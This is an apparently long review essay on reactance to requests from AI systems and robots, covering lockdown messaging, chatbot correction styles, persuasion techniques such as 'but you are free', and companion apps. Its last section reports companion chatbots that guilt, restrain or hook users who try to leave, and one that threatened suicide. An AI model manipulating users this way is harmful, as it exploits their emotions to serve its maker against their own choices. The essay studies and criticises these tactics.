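*You Must Stay at Home!* takes its title from the words Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, used to announce the first COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020. Krpan and Dolan ran three studies that year testing whether such commands backfire. The first gave mostly null results, so for the next two they added more measures of reactance and recruited enough people to detect small effects.

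The third study, with 1,969 people in Britain, is the most useful. Participants read six recommendations, such as washing their hands often and keeping two metres from others, and picked one that they thought they could follow better. A control group got no further message. A second group got a polite request to do their best, with a reminder that they were not obliged to. A third group read that they absolutely must follow the recommendation under every circumstance that day and for the next two days. Three days later, Krpan and Dolan asked everyone how often they had followed their chosen recommendation.

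People disliked the command. On a seven-point scale, they rated its threat to their autonomy at 4.5, compared with about 2.9 for both the polite request and the control condition. Anger at the message averaged 3.5 for the command and 2.3 for the polite request. Krpan and Dolan also asked how angry people felt in general, and found no difference between the command and the control condition, so the command doesn't seem to have worsened their mood more widely.

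The control group provides a baseline that most reactance studies lack. On a scale from 0 to 10, intentions to follow the chosen recommendation averaged 5.2 with no message, 5.7 after the command and 6.4 after the polite request. People therefore intended to do more after an order that annoyed them than after no message at all. Without the control group, the gap between the two messages would have suggested that reactance had lowered intentions. The second study, with 1,719 people, had no polite version, but commands raised intentions there too, for both COVID-19 rules and general health advice such as sleeping longer.

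Krpan and Dolan also estimated how much reactance weakened the command. In their statistical model, the command would have raised intentions by about 1.5 points over the control condition if it had provoked no perceived threat or anger. Those feelings reduced the gain by about 0.9 points. The model assumes that the feelings caused the lower intentions, which is open to the same doubt as in the thermostat experiment. If the assumption is right, reactance removed more than half of the command's effect but still left it positive.

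People's reported behaviour hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (very often), compliance with the chosen recommendation averaged 1.83 after the command, 1.87 with no message and 2.04 after the polite request. The gap between the command and the polite request was no longer significant after Krpan and Dolan corrected for the number of tests. When they pooled this result with the first study's, the gap shrank to 0.02, but the margin of error ran from –0.34 to 0.39, so wording could still have a modest effect.

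This is weaker evidence against reactance than it may seem. The command also raised intentions compared with no message, and that increase did not show up in behaviour either. If one online message can't change what people do over the next few days, a study that uses one is a poor test of whether anger at the message can. Krpan and Dolan also relied on self-reports, and someone who has broken a pandemic rule has reasons not to admit it.

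The messages came from human researchers, so the studies can't show whether people react differently to an AI. But they measure the effect of wording alone, in samples far larger than those in the robot experiments. Commands provoked a lot of anger but barely changed behaviour, so a high reactance score for an AI's message is not enough to conclude that people will disobey it.

Two differences could make resistance to an AI agent stronger than this. A pandemic rule has an obvious public purpose, and in the second study, people who thought their choices affected society felt less threatened by the command, relative to the control condition. An agent rearranging someone's calendar has no such purpose. An agent also usually asks for approval on the spot, while any anger is fresh, whereas Krpan and Dolan's participants had days to calm down or forget.

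### A rule from ChatGPT

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) compared an AI with a human and recorded what people did when obedience cost them money. In the experiment, 977 Americans each saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to press it only after a minus sign had changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

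Half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the pointless rule, and the other half read that another member of the survey website had. Suri and colleagues expected people to follow the human's rule more often, but 64.3% followed ChatGPT's and 63.9% followed the human's. With samples of this size, a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction would fit the data.

Participants gave up the money even though they noticed who had set the rule. They felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow member of the website, and those who got ChatGPT's rule were less likely to feel that it came from a real person.

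Suri and colleagues did not measure reactance, so people may have resented the rule and followed it anyway. The study also had no group without a rule, which would have shown whether anyone pressed the button early out of defiance. The third or so who broke the rule may just have wanted the money. Participants may also have seen the researchers, who ran the study and paid them, as the real authority behind the rule. That doesn't make the result irrelevant, because an AI agent inside a bank or a government office would borrow authority in the same way.

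### From feeling to behaviour

None of these studies measured both felt reactance and observed behaviour towards an AI, so the best estimate of the gap between the two comes from putting the thermostat and lockdown results on a common scale. The table gives the effect of a command relative to milder wording, in standard deviations calculated from the published figures.

| Effect of a command | *Don’t touch that dial*: "must" against "might" | Krpan and Dolan, third study: command against polite request |
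|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | About 1.0 higher | About 1.0 higher |
| Anger | About 0.75 higher | About 0.75 higher |
| Acceptance or intention | No detectable difference | About 0.2 lower |
| Reported behaviour | Not measured | About 0.15 lower, not significant after correction |

The two studies found very similar effects on feelings, though one concerned an imaginary thermostat and the other a real pandemic. In both, the effect on anger was about twice the pooled effect of forceful language in health messages, so both provocations were strong by the standards of the field. Between a quarter and a third of the effect on anger carried over to intentions in the lockdown study, but there was no detectable carryover in the thermostat study.

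Suppose half of an agent's users would approve a politely worded request. If phrasing it as a command lowered their willingness by 0.2 standard deviations, about 42 in 100 would approve it instead of 50. This estimate assumes that every changed intention becomes a changed decision, which did not reliably happen in the lockdown study.

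## A robot at the lift and a chatbot that corrects its user: how wording and expectations lower reactance

The polite request in Krpan and Dolan's lockdown study was for everyone's benefit, and the people making it had no personal stake in the answer. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) tested politeness when interests conflict, with a robot and a person who want the same lift.

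In June 2023, 335 people took part in an online study. They imagined arriving home at a high-rise building with heavy shopping and little time. The only lift had room for either them or a humanoid robot delivering food. Anyone who let the robot go first actually had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

Before the robot appeared, participants read in a short description that it was either submissive and would give priority to humans, or dominant and would not always do so. Those who read that it was dominant put the chance of it going first at 75% on average, compared with 30% among those who read that it was submissive.

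The robot then made either an appeal, "Would you please let me go first?", or a command, "Let me go first!" In both cases, it added that it urgently had to deliver the food before it got cold. Participants chose who should take the lift before seeing the robot go in or wait. In an earlier round, the robot had made no request, which gives a baseline for each group.

| Robot people expected | Request | What the robot then did | Let it go first with no request | Let it go first after the request |
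|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| Assertive | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |
| Submissive | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| Submissive | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| Submissive | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| Submissive | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |

Babel and colleagues emphasise the top row, where five in six people gave way when they expected an assertive robot and it asked politely. This group's lead is uncertain, because the difference from the groups at 68% and 65% was not statistically significant, and the group was already the most willing to give way before the robot asked for anything. The robot's going first could not have persuaded anyone in that round, since people chose before they saw what it would do. At most, they remembered it going first in the previous round.

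Babel and colleagues also conclude that the appeal was no more effective than the command, which may be too cautious. They compared the two requests separately in three pairs of groups, with only about 110 people in each comparison. The appeal did better in all three, though none of the differences was significant. Averaged across the groups, 71% of people gave way to the appeal and 57% to the command, and a single test on the whole sample would probably have found a difference. The appeal groups started out slightly more willing (40% against 36%), so politeness raised the share who gave way by perhaps ten percentage points, close to the eight points estimated from the lockdown study.

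More people gave way even when the robot commanded them to than when it made no request, so there was no boomerang effect on average. Some of the increase may have come from turn-taking, though. The round without a request always came first, and people who had already taken the lift once may have felt it was the robot's turn.

### When asking nicely makes things worse

The command produced more reactance than the appeal, as forceful wording does in health messages. Among people who expected an assertive robot, reactance was lower when the robot asked politely before going in than when it went in silently. But among people who expected a submissive robot, and whose robot waited, reactance was higher when it asked than when it stayed silent.

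Brehm's theory can explain both results, because it treats a freedom as something people believe they have, and the description of the robot changed that belief before the robot made any request. People who expected a submissive robot believed the lift was theirs, so even "would you please" threatened that freedom. People who expected the robot to push in had less freedom to lose, and its question gave them a choice they had not expected.

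Polite wording did not lower reactance when the robot ignored people's choice to take the lift first. In the two groups that expected the robot to wait but saw it go first, the people who had made that choice had average reactance scores of 5.60 after the appeal and 5.48 after the command. People in the same groups who had agreed to let the robot go first averaged 2.43 and 3.13.

It is encouraging that people still objected when a polite robot took their choice away. But the robot was already in the lift when they objected, and Babel and colleagues measured reactance after it had moved, so the high scores can't show that reactance made people refuse.

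Status probably explains part of the resistance. When asked what the robot was to them, 41% of participants called it a machine, 30% an assistant, 16% a tool and 12% a servant. They were also asked how they would treat a human courier who behaved the same way. In three of the six groups, all of which expected a submissive robot, significantly more people would have given way to the human. For example, 72% would have obeyed a courier's command, while 50% obeyed the robot's. The comparison is rough because participants watched the robot on video but had to imagine the courier, which may have made it easier to say they would give way to the courier.

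Babel and colleagues suggest that the public may need to stop seeing service robots as servants, and they ask whether robots doing human jobs should have some right to priority. This makes sense for a robot carrying urgent medicine. They also worry about older people who need the lift, and suggest that people should perhaps always be able to refuse a robot without fearing consequences such as shame. Reactance that depends on people ranking robots low may not last as a safeguard, because that ranking can change. In this experiment, a two-sentence description was enough to change what people expected of the robot.

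Expectations may be harder to shift in real life. About 93% of the participants had no experience with robots, so they had little to compare with the description. They also saw only a single encounter on video, so they could not step in front of the robot or meet it again the next day.

### Three ways to correct a user

The delivery robot's request was for its own benefit, but many chatbots give advice meant to benefit the user. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 Americans talked to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that corrected their plans. Participants played characters who had decided to follow a recommendation and were about to go against it. One character had high blood pressure and had resolved to eat better, but now wanted a large fast-food meal. Each participant played one scenario that affected only the character and one that affected society, such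 as taking a plane instead of a train.

The chatbot used one of three styles. Suppose a man tells it he is about to drive half a mile to the gym. In the direct style, it might reply, "You should not drive to the gym. You should walk." In the polite style, it might reply, "It's your decision, but have you thought about walking? It could be a pleasant warm-up." In the third style, verbal leakage, the chatbot seems to let its real opinion slip before correcting itself. It might reply, "Oh, so you're driving to the treadmill... um, I mean, maybe you could walk?"

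The first five rows below are average ratings on seven-point scales. The last comes from written answers about how the reply affected people's plans.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change their plan | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |

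The direct style produced about 0.7 standard deviations more anger than the polite one, much like the commands in the thermostat and lockdown studies. This time intentions also differed widely, with three times as many people saying they would change their plans after a polite correction as after a direct one.

Politeness probably explains only part of that. The researchers told the model that it did not need to give reasons in the direct style, while the other two styles could include them. "It could be a pleasant warm-up" gives a reason as well as being polite, and a reason alone can raise acceptance, as the weather report did in the thermostat experiment. Participants were also giving up plans the researchers had assigned them, which is easier than giving up their own.

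Verbal leakage angered people about as much as the direct style and seemed just as threatening to their freedom. Yet people found it more persuasive, and twice as many said they would change their plans, so reactance alone did not determine how persuasive a correction was. Giving reasons may have helped, and so may guilt. One participant wrote, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it". Another felt so ashamed and upset that they would probably not have eaten at all. A message can therefore provoke reactance and still persuade people by making them feel bad about refusing.

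### The price of being inoffensive

Although the polite chatbot did best, many people called it bland and generic, and one said they would "probably just forget about it". Verbal leakage annoyed some people, but others found it funny or like a sarcastic friend. Cox and colleagues therefore see a trade-off, because designers who remove everything that might provoke reactance may also remove what keeps people interested.

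The experiment gives only weak support for the downside in this trade-off. All three styles did about equally well at grabbing people's attention and making them stop and think, and the style people found boring changed the most plans. Boredom might matter more after many reminders, but the study took participants about eight minutes, which is too short to test that. Cox and colleagues also cite research on a robot exercise coach, in which people sometimes found the polite version insincere and worked harder for the rude one.

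Some participants described a boomerang effect from the direct style. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This is a clear account of reactance, and of someone rejecting advice they believed to be good. But participants in a role-play lose nothing by acting out of spite, and the study had no group without a correction, so it can't show how often the chatbot made people more determined than they already were.

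The direct style was also less persuasive on social matters than on personal ones (2.39 against 2.84). One person objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". As with the robot at the lift, people seemed to object to a machine overstepping its role. Such resistance would be useful if it were reliable, because an AI system that pushes people on whether or how to vote could do more harm than one that pushes them on when to go to bed. However, the corresponding difference in anger fell just short of significance.

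Cox and colleagues recommend asking new users whether they want a chatbot that behaves like a coach or like an assistant. A user who chose the coach expects and has agreed to bluntness, so it should provoke less reactance. This respects the user's wishes as long as the coaching stays within what they agreed to. But someone who picks the coach in January to help them run more may also be less wary in June, when it tells them to buy a premium subscription.

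### "But you are free to refuse"

Unlike politeness, which softens the request itself, an older technique leaves the request unchanged and adds a sentence such as "but you are free to accept or refuse". Pascual, Salanova and colleagues, in *Does “chaining” always work towards compliance gaining?*, trace it to work by Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual in 2000. In one of their own tests, students stopped 628 people walking alone in Shanghai and Bordeaux and asked them to donate towards cancer prevention and detection. Adding the sentence multiplied the odds of a donation by 2.63. If 10 in 100 people had given without it, about 23 in 100 would have given with it.

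When the students used the sentence about freedom and also mentioned that many people had already donated, the message did no better than the plain request. In a second study, with 1,576 people in Tunisia, France and Moldova, the combination worked only as well as either sentence alone. Pascual and colleagues think the two sentences conflict, because one emphasizes people's freedom to decide and the other presses them to follow the crowd.

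*The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, a summary for general readers, reports that Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies with more than 22,000 people and found that the sentence doubled the chance of a yes. The exact words hardly mattered, and "do not feel obliged" did just as well. The technique worked best face to face and somewhat less well over email.

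Telling people they are free to refuse a request may work better than asking politely. *Testing the reactance vs. the reciprocity of politeness explanations* (Carpenter and Pascual, 2016) reports a survey of 131 Americans in which a request with this reminder seemed less threatening to freedom than a plain or a polite one. In a field study of 840 people in France, Norway and the United States, more people also complied with the request when it included the reminder than with either alternative. *Free to Say No* (2017) adds two American field experiments in which "feel free to say no" made people more likely to complete a survey and to lend a stranger their phone.

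A later analysis makes these results much harder to trust. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which was stronger face to face. But it rated only seven of the studies as having a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a margin of error from –0.18 to 0.40. Those seven studies are consistent with anything from a slight backfire to nearly the full effect.

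Fillon and colleagues also estimated that studies like these, given their size and the strength of the evidence, should produce a statistically significant result 6% of the time. If the technique did nothing, chance alone would produce one about 5% of the time. So many successes are unlikely with so little statistical power, so researchers have probably left many failures unpublished. Pascual, who helped introduce the technique, co-wrote this critique, so hostility to the technique can't explain it.

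The early work also calls for caution because a journal withdrew five of Guéguen's papers, citing implausible methods and data among other problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025). None of the five concerns "but you are free", and his university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. But Nick Brown, one of the researchers who examined his work, told Retraction Watch that the problem affects dozens of Guéguen's papers, perhaps a hundred or more.

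The technique may still work, particularly in person. But most AI agents communicate in writing, where even the favourable reviews found it weaker. There is no good reason to expect it to double the number of people who approve an agent's request.

### Jokes, stories and warnings

A joke might reduce reactance by making advice feel less controlling. One participant in the chatbot study called verbal leakage "funny and disarming", while others found it snarky or rude. On average, leakage threatened people's freedom as much as the direct style did, so jokes are not a dependable way to avoid reactance. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which a humorous chatbot encouraged people to change their behaviour, but their own experiment did not separate humour from hesitation and guilt.

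Hesitation alone may increase compliance. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment with thousands of users in which filler words and interjections made people more engaged with a voice agent and more likely to comply, even though the words carried no information about whether the request was a good one. They also cite Boos and colleagues, who warn that a robot's apparent slips can provoke reactance if people read them as manipulative. Filler words might therefore stop helping an agent once its users realise they were added on purpose.

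Stories should reduce reactance because they give listeners less to resist. An anecdote about someone who skipped the dentist and lost a tooth contains no instruction, and listeners draw the conclusion themselves, much as people did when Sumi and Osawa's virtual dog looked sadly at the rubbish.

Warnings can set off reactance, as in the research that Fransen and colleagues review, but they can also prevent it. Cox and colleagues cite work in which preparing people for uncomfortable or probing questions made them accept, or even value, an exchange that would otherwise have caused reactance. The effect may depend on what the warning reveals. "This assistant earns a commission on the hotels it suggests" exposes a motive and gives people grounds to resist. "This assistant will ask blunt questions because they help people stick to a budget" makes the pressure seem normal and explains its purpose.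 The description of the dominant robot at the lift is a warning of the second kind, and a company introducing its own product would have good reason to prefer that kind.

Politeness has the most support from experiments with artificial speakers, from both the lift robot and the chatbot. The evidence on expectations comes from the lift experiment, and there are some results on humour and hesitation from chatbots and voice agents. The donation experiments on "but you are free" all used human speakers. Cox and colleagues compare verbal leakage to that technique because both try to make a message feel less controlling, but their chatbot did not tell anyone that they were free to refuse.

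### One appointment, three requests

The calendar agent's original message to the woman with the dentist appointment used controlling language: "You must move the dentist to Friday. Approve the change now." This wording greatly threatens her freedom because it leaves only one acceptable answer. "Now" also takes away the option of thinking about it until the evening.

The polite version is, "Could we move the dentist to Friday, so that you don't miss your meeting?" Asking a question makes the threat smaller, so less reactance should arise. The second half gives a reason, which limits the threat to this one clash. To test the effect of politeness alone, a researcher would have to remove the reason or add it to the command as well.

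The choice-restoring version is, "Please move the dentist to Friday. You are free to keep Wednesday if you prefer." The first sentence still tells her what to do, so it may cause some reactance. The second addresses the last step of Brehm's theory, in which a person tries to get the freedom back. She has less need to prove that she can refuse, because the agent has just said she can.

The lift experiment suggests another approach, which acts on the first step. When the woman installed the agent, a screen might have told her, "Your assistant reschedules appointments that clash with work." If she took this in, she may no longer expect to decide whether the appointment stays on Wednesday, and even the blunt message will feel less threatening. In all these versions, the appointment goes to the same place on the same day. The wording also doesn't specify what will happen if she doesn't answer.

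### Is the choice real?

Soft wording can respect a person's freedom. If the woman can keep Wednesday, telling her so is accurate and useful, and an agent that gave her blunt orders would not make her any freer. In the chatbot study, one person who got the polite version wrote that it made them "feel like I was in charge of my final decision". That feeling was correct, since nothing stopped participants from sticking to their plans.

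But the feeling of freedom is also easy to produce. Pascual and colleagues quote the French psychologists Joule and Beauvois: "there is nothing easier than creating a context of freedom". They give two explanations for the technique, which may both be true. In the reactance account, the sentence removes an irritation that was stopping people from saying yes. In the commitment account, which comes from the psychologist Charles Kiesler, people who feel free when they act commit themselves more strongly to the action. If the commitment account is right, the sentence is itself a source of influence, which people are unlikely to notice because they experience the decision as their own.

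People seem to find gentle influence harder to see. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in Britain to imagine someone trying to talk them into something that would benefit the persuader, such as handing over money. Participants rated 40 techniques on seven-point scales. They gave friendliness and helpfulness the highest score for hidden intentions (5.06) and the lowest for harm (2.11). They also rated humour and storytelling as fairly hidden and fairly harmless. Forcefulness scored 1.84 for hidden intentions and 5.92 for harm. Participants expected friendliness to work better on them than force (4.23 against 2.66).

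These are opinions about imagined human persuaders, and people may misjudge what works on them. Still, they fit what reactance theory would predict. People notice and resent techniques that openly restrict their choices, while friendliness from someone who wants their money can pass as ordinary friendliness. Cox and colleagues mention a negotiation experiment by Terada and colleagues in which an artificial agent won larger concessions when it was polite by hinting at what it wanted, while a warmer kind of politeness led to fairer agreements.

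The practical test of an agent's request is how easily the person can say no. A message that ends "you are free to keep Wednesday" leaves the woman free to choose if it has a "Keep Wednesday" button as prominent as "Approve", and if the appointment stays unchanged when she ignores the message. If the only button is "Approve", or silence counts as consent, the sentence hides the pressure. Her reactance may be equally low in both cases, because she reacts to the threat she perceives. A system that learns from its approval rate could start adding the reassuring sentence without anyone choosing it, and could just as easily remove the "Keep Wednesday" button.

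Counting how many people agree to a request doesn't show whether its wording helped or manipulated them. When "feel free to say no" led more people to lend a stranger their phone, some may have been happy to help once the pressure was gone, while others may have agreed when they would rather have refused. Researchers could test this better by including requests that were bad for people and asking them some days later whether they still endorsed their decision. If the phrase raised compliance with bad requests as much as with good ones, it would be weakening people's resistance without improving their choices.

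## Companion apps that resist a goodbye: anger that keeps people talking

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot has decided to leave and knows they are free to go, so an attempt to keep them clearly threatens a freedom in Brehm's sense. The attempt also serves the app's maker more than the user. If reactance protects people anywhere from AI that serves its maker's interests, it should do so here.

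Companion apps sell chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited how popular apps reply to a goodbye, then tested those replies in three experiments with nearly 3,500 American adults.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched for 60 parting expressions and found at least one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Most people apparently just close the window, so the app has no goodbye to answer. But in the longest conversations, the share rose above half. This is partly because a long conversation has more room for a word like "bye", but heavy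 users may also treat the chatbot more like a person. If so, they would also encounter replies that resist a goodbye most often.

### 1,200 goodbyes

For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies from each of six apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges of small talk, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. In the abstract, they describe the sample as "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' side of the conversations was real.

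Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* gives 43%, and the paper's own discussion gives "nearly half", but the counts for the five apps add up to 374 replies out of 1,000.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), which De Freitas and colleagues call emotional neglect. Another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. In 16%, the chatbot hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie or "one more thing". The researchers call this FOMO (fear of missing out), but "curiosity hook" describes it better. Coercive restraint,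 in which the chatbot role-played grabbing the user by the arm, made up 13%. A few replies ignored the goodbye, and some combined several tactics.

It isn't clear who is responsible for these lines. Character.ai hosts millions of characters that users created, and a jealous boyfriend character may cling because someone wrote him that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the absence of manipulative replies from Flourish as a sign that manipulation is a design choice. Flourish is evidence that a companion app can let users leave, but it is also a public benefit corporation with no advertising or paid extras, and we can't tell from one app which of these differences matters.

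### What people did next

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. A message then told them that their required time was over and to send a farewell. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could press a prominent button to end the conversation, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They did not know that they would earn a little extra for staying.

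After the neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. After coercive restraint they sent 1.59, and after the curiosity hook ("But before you go, I want to say one more thing") they sent 3.60. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14x", is so large mainly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds. That is little time for one person, but it would add up across an app with millions of users.

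People sent more messages, wrote more words and stayed longer after each of the five manipulative replies than after the neutral one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the neutral reply closed the conversation and the others left something to respond to. The experiment didn't include a friendly reply such as "Bye! Any plans for tonight?", which might also have kept people for a minute. The hook had a further advantage, since people had to write back to find out what the "one more thing" was.

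### Arguing is a way of staying

Afterwards, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and how interested they had been in continuing. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate which feelings linked the replies to the extra conversation. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not for any extra time. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not account for any of the extra conversation.

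Anger can keep people in a conversation they wanted to end. Criticising whoever threatened a freedom is one of Brehm's ways of restoring it, and the easiest way to criticise a chatbot is to reply in the chat. One participant, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another, told that Jessie existed only for them, wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

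A user may mean an angry reply as defiance, but the app's usage figures still count it as another message. With the thermostat or the lift robot, anger at worst failed to change the user's decision. A companion app's request is to keep talking, so users who object to it in the chat are complying with it. Restraint drew almost as many words from users as the curiosity hook did (16 against 17), even though it kept them in the chat for only about two thirds as long.

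How much a company gains from angry replies depends on how it charges. Replies that add no time are worth little to an app that sells advertising by the minute, but more to one that limits free messages. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. She said arguing used up her free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay for more".

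Polite replies were more common than angry ones. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative farewell, 50 for each tactic. In 75.4% of those they coded, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of replies were polite, 31% were curious and 15% were negative. Even after coercive restraint, more people replied politely (43.5%) than negatively (32.6%). One person offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

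Politeness may therefore explain more of the extra conversation than anger does. The statistical analysis could not test this, because the questionnaire measured guilt but not the wish to be polite. The coding also left out everyone who closed the chat without replying. Some of them may have been the most reactant people in the experiment, and their reactance would have worked as a safeguard by making them leave.

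A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the curiosity hook depends on rapport. Half the participants chatted for 5 minutes before saying goodbye and half for 15, and the hook worked equally well in both groups. People stayed to find out what came next. Compared with a plain goodbye, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment unchanged at about 57. Ten extra minutes with a stranger builds very little rapport, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of attachment.

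### Which replies make people want to quit?

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company called Companiona. They read a single exchange in which the user said they were leaving and the chatbot gave one of the six replies. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table compares their answers with what a different group of people did in the experiment with Jessie.

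| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

Coercive restraint raised people's intent to quit by 28 points, but the curiosity hook, which kept them talking longest, did not raise it. People's wish to warn others about the app averaged 67 after restraint and about 36 after both the hook and the neutral reply. People also rated the company as more deserving of a lawsuit after restraint (37 against 17), but not after the hook. If these ratings reflect reactance, coercive restraint provoked it but the hook, the most effective tactic, did not.

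Emotional neglect seems like a poor tactic for a company, since it prolonged conversations the least and provoked almost as much backlash as restraint. Yet the audited apps used it more often than the hook. Nobody seems to have tuned these replies to keep people talking without annoying them, although a system trained on results might learn to do so.

De Freitas says in a podcast report, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But participants in the last experiment rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the hook was a trick and not minded it much. Persuasion knowledge does not always produce reactance, because a person can recognise a cliffhanger and still want the next episode. The hook also offers users something while leaving them free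 to go, so in Brehm's terms there is little threat to react against.

### Reasons for doubt

De Freitas and colleagues describe the anger as "reactance-based", but they measured only whether people felt angry, aggravated or mad, not perceived threat or negative thoughts. An unfamiliar chatbot that suddenly role-plays grabbing someone's arm can irritate people simply because it is creepy. Some of the pushback in the coded conversations was of this kind.

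Another problem is that people rated their anger after the conversation was over, and Jessie sometimes went on pleading, with lines such as "Don't I matter to you at all?" Someone who had spent three minutes trying to leave might well remember being angrier at the start than they were. In that case, the long conversation produced at least part of the anger they reported. The researchers assigned Jessie's replies at random, so the replies did cause the extra messages, but the role of anger is as uncertain as the role of liking in Ghazali's experiment with robot faces.

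The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so leaving was less of a personal choice than it would be for someone who needs to sleep. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also notes that the participants were ordinary adults doing a paid task. Devoted users might forgive clinging that strangers find off-putting, or they might find it much harder to resist.

The evidence on quitting is weaker still. People read one line from an invented app they had no reason to keep, and no one deleted anything. For this experiment, De Freitas and colleagues also replaced the warm neutral goodbye with a colder one, "Okay. That's all for now". If the coldness put people off, it would have raised the baseline intention to quit and could have hidden a small backlash against the hook. Because the experiments used different people, they can't show whether the people who stayed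 longest were also the ones who later wanted to quit.

Some backlash appeared outside the questionnaires. After the experiment with Jessie, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, and others joined in, calling the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". Several compared it to former friends or partners. Their complaints about the needy replies fit the pattern in the table.

Chen and Hiniker's interviews are independent evidence that these tactics occur in long relationships, though they don't test the experimental results. One woman wanted to break up with a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book, and the chatbot responded by threatening suicide. She ended the relationship anyway and said she was scared to try another. Her reaction seems closer to fear than to reactance.

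Other people found gentler appeals harder to resist. A woman who had decided to delete her companion after an exam said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid couldn't stick to his decision because the characters waved and moved their faces as they talked. Another woman showed plenty of reactance, objecting repeatedly and arguing with her companion when it turned every topic into sex. The companion didn't change, and she was still in the relationship when Chen and Hiniker spoke to her.

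We can't tell how common any of this is from sixteen people, some of whom the researchers found through their public posts. There is also evidence that not everyone finds companions so hard to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

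### Laws about leaving

Legislators have started to regulate how companion apps respond to a goodbye, mostly when the user is a child. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include limits on manipulation.

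Disclosure is unlikely to help much with farewells. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The participants who politely excused themselves to Jessie also knew it was a chatbot.

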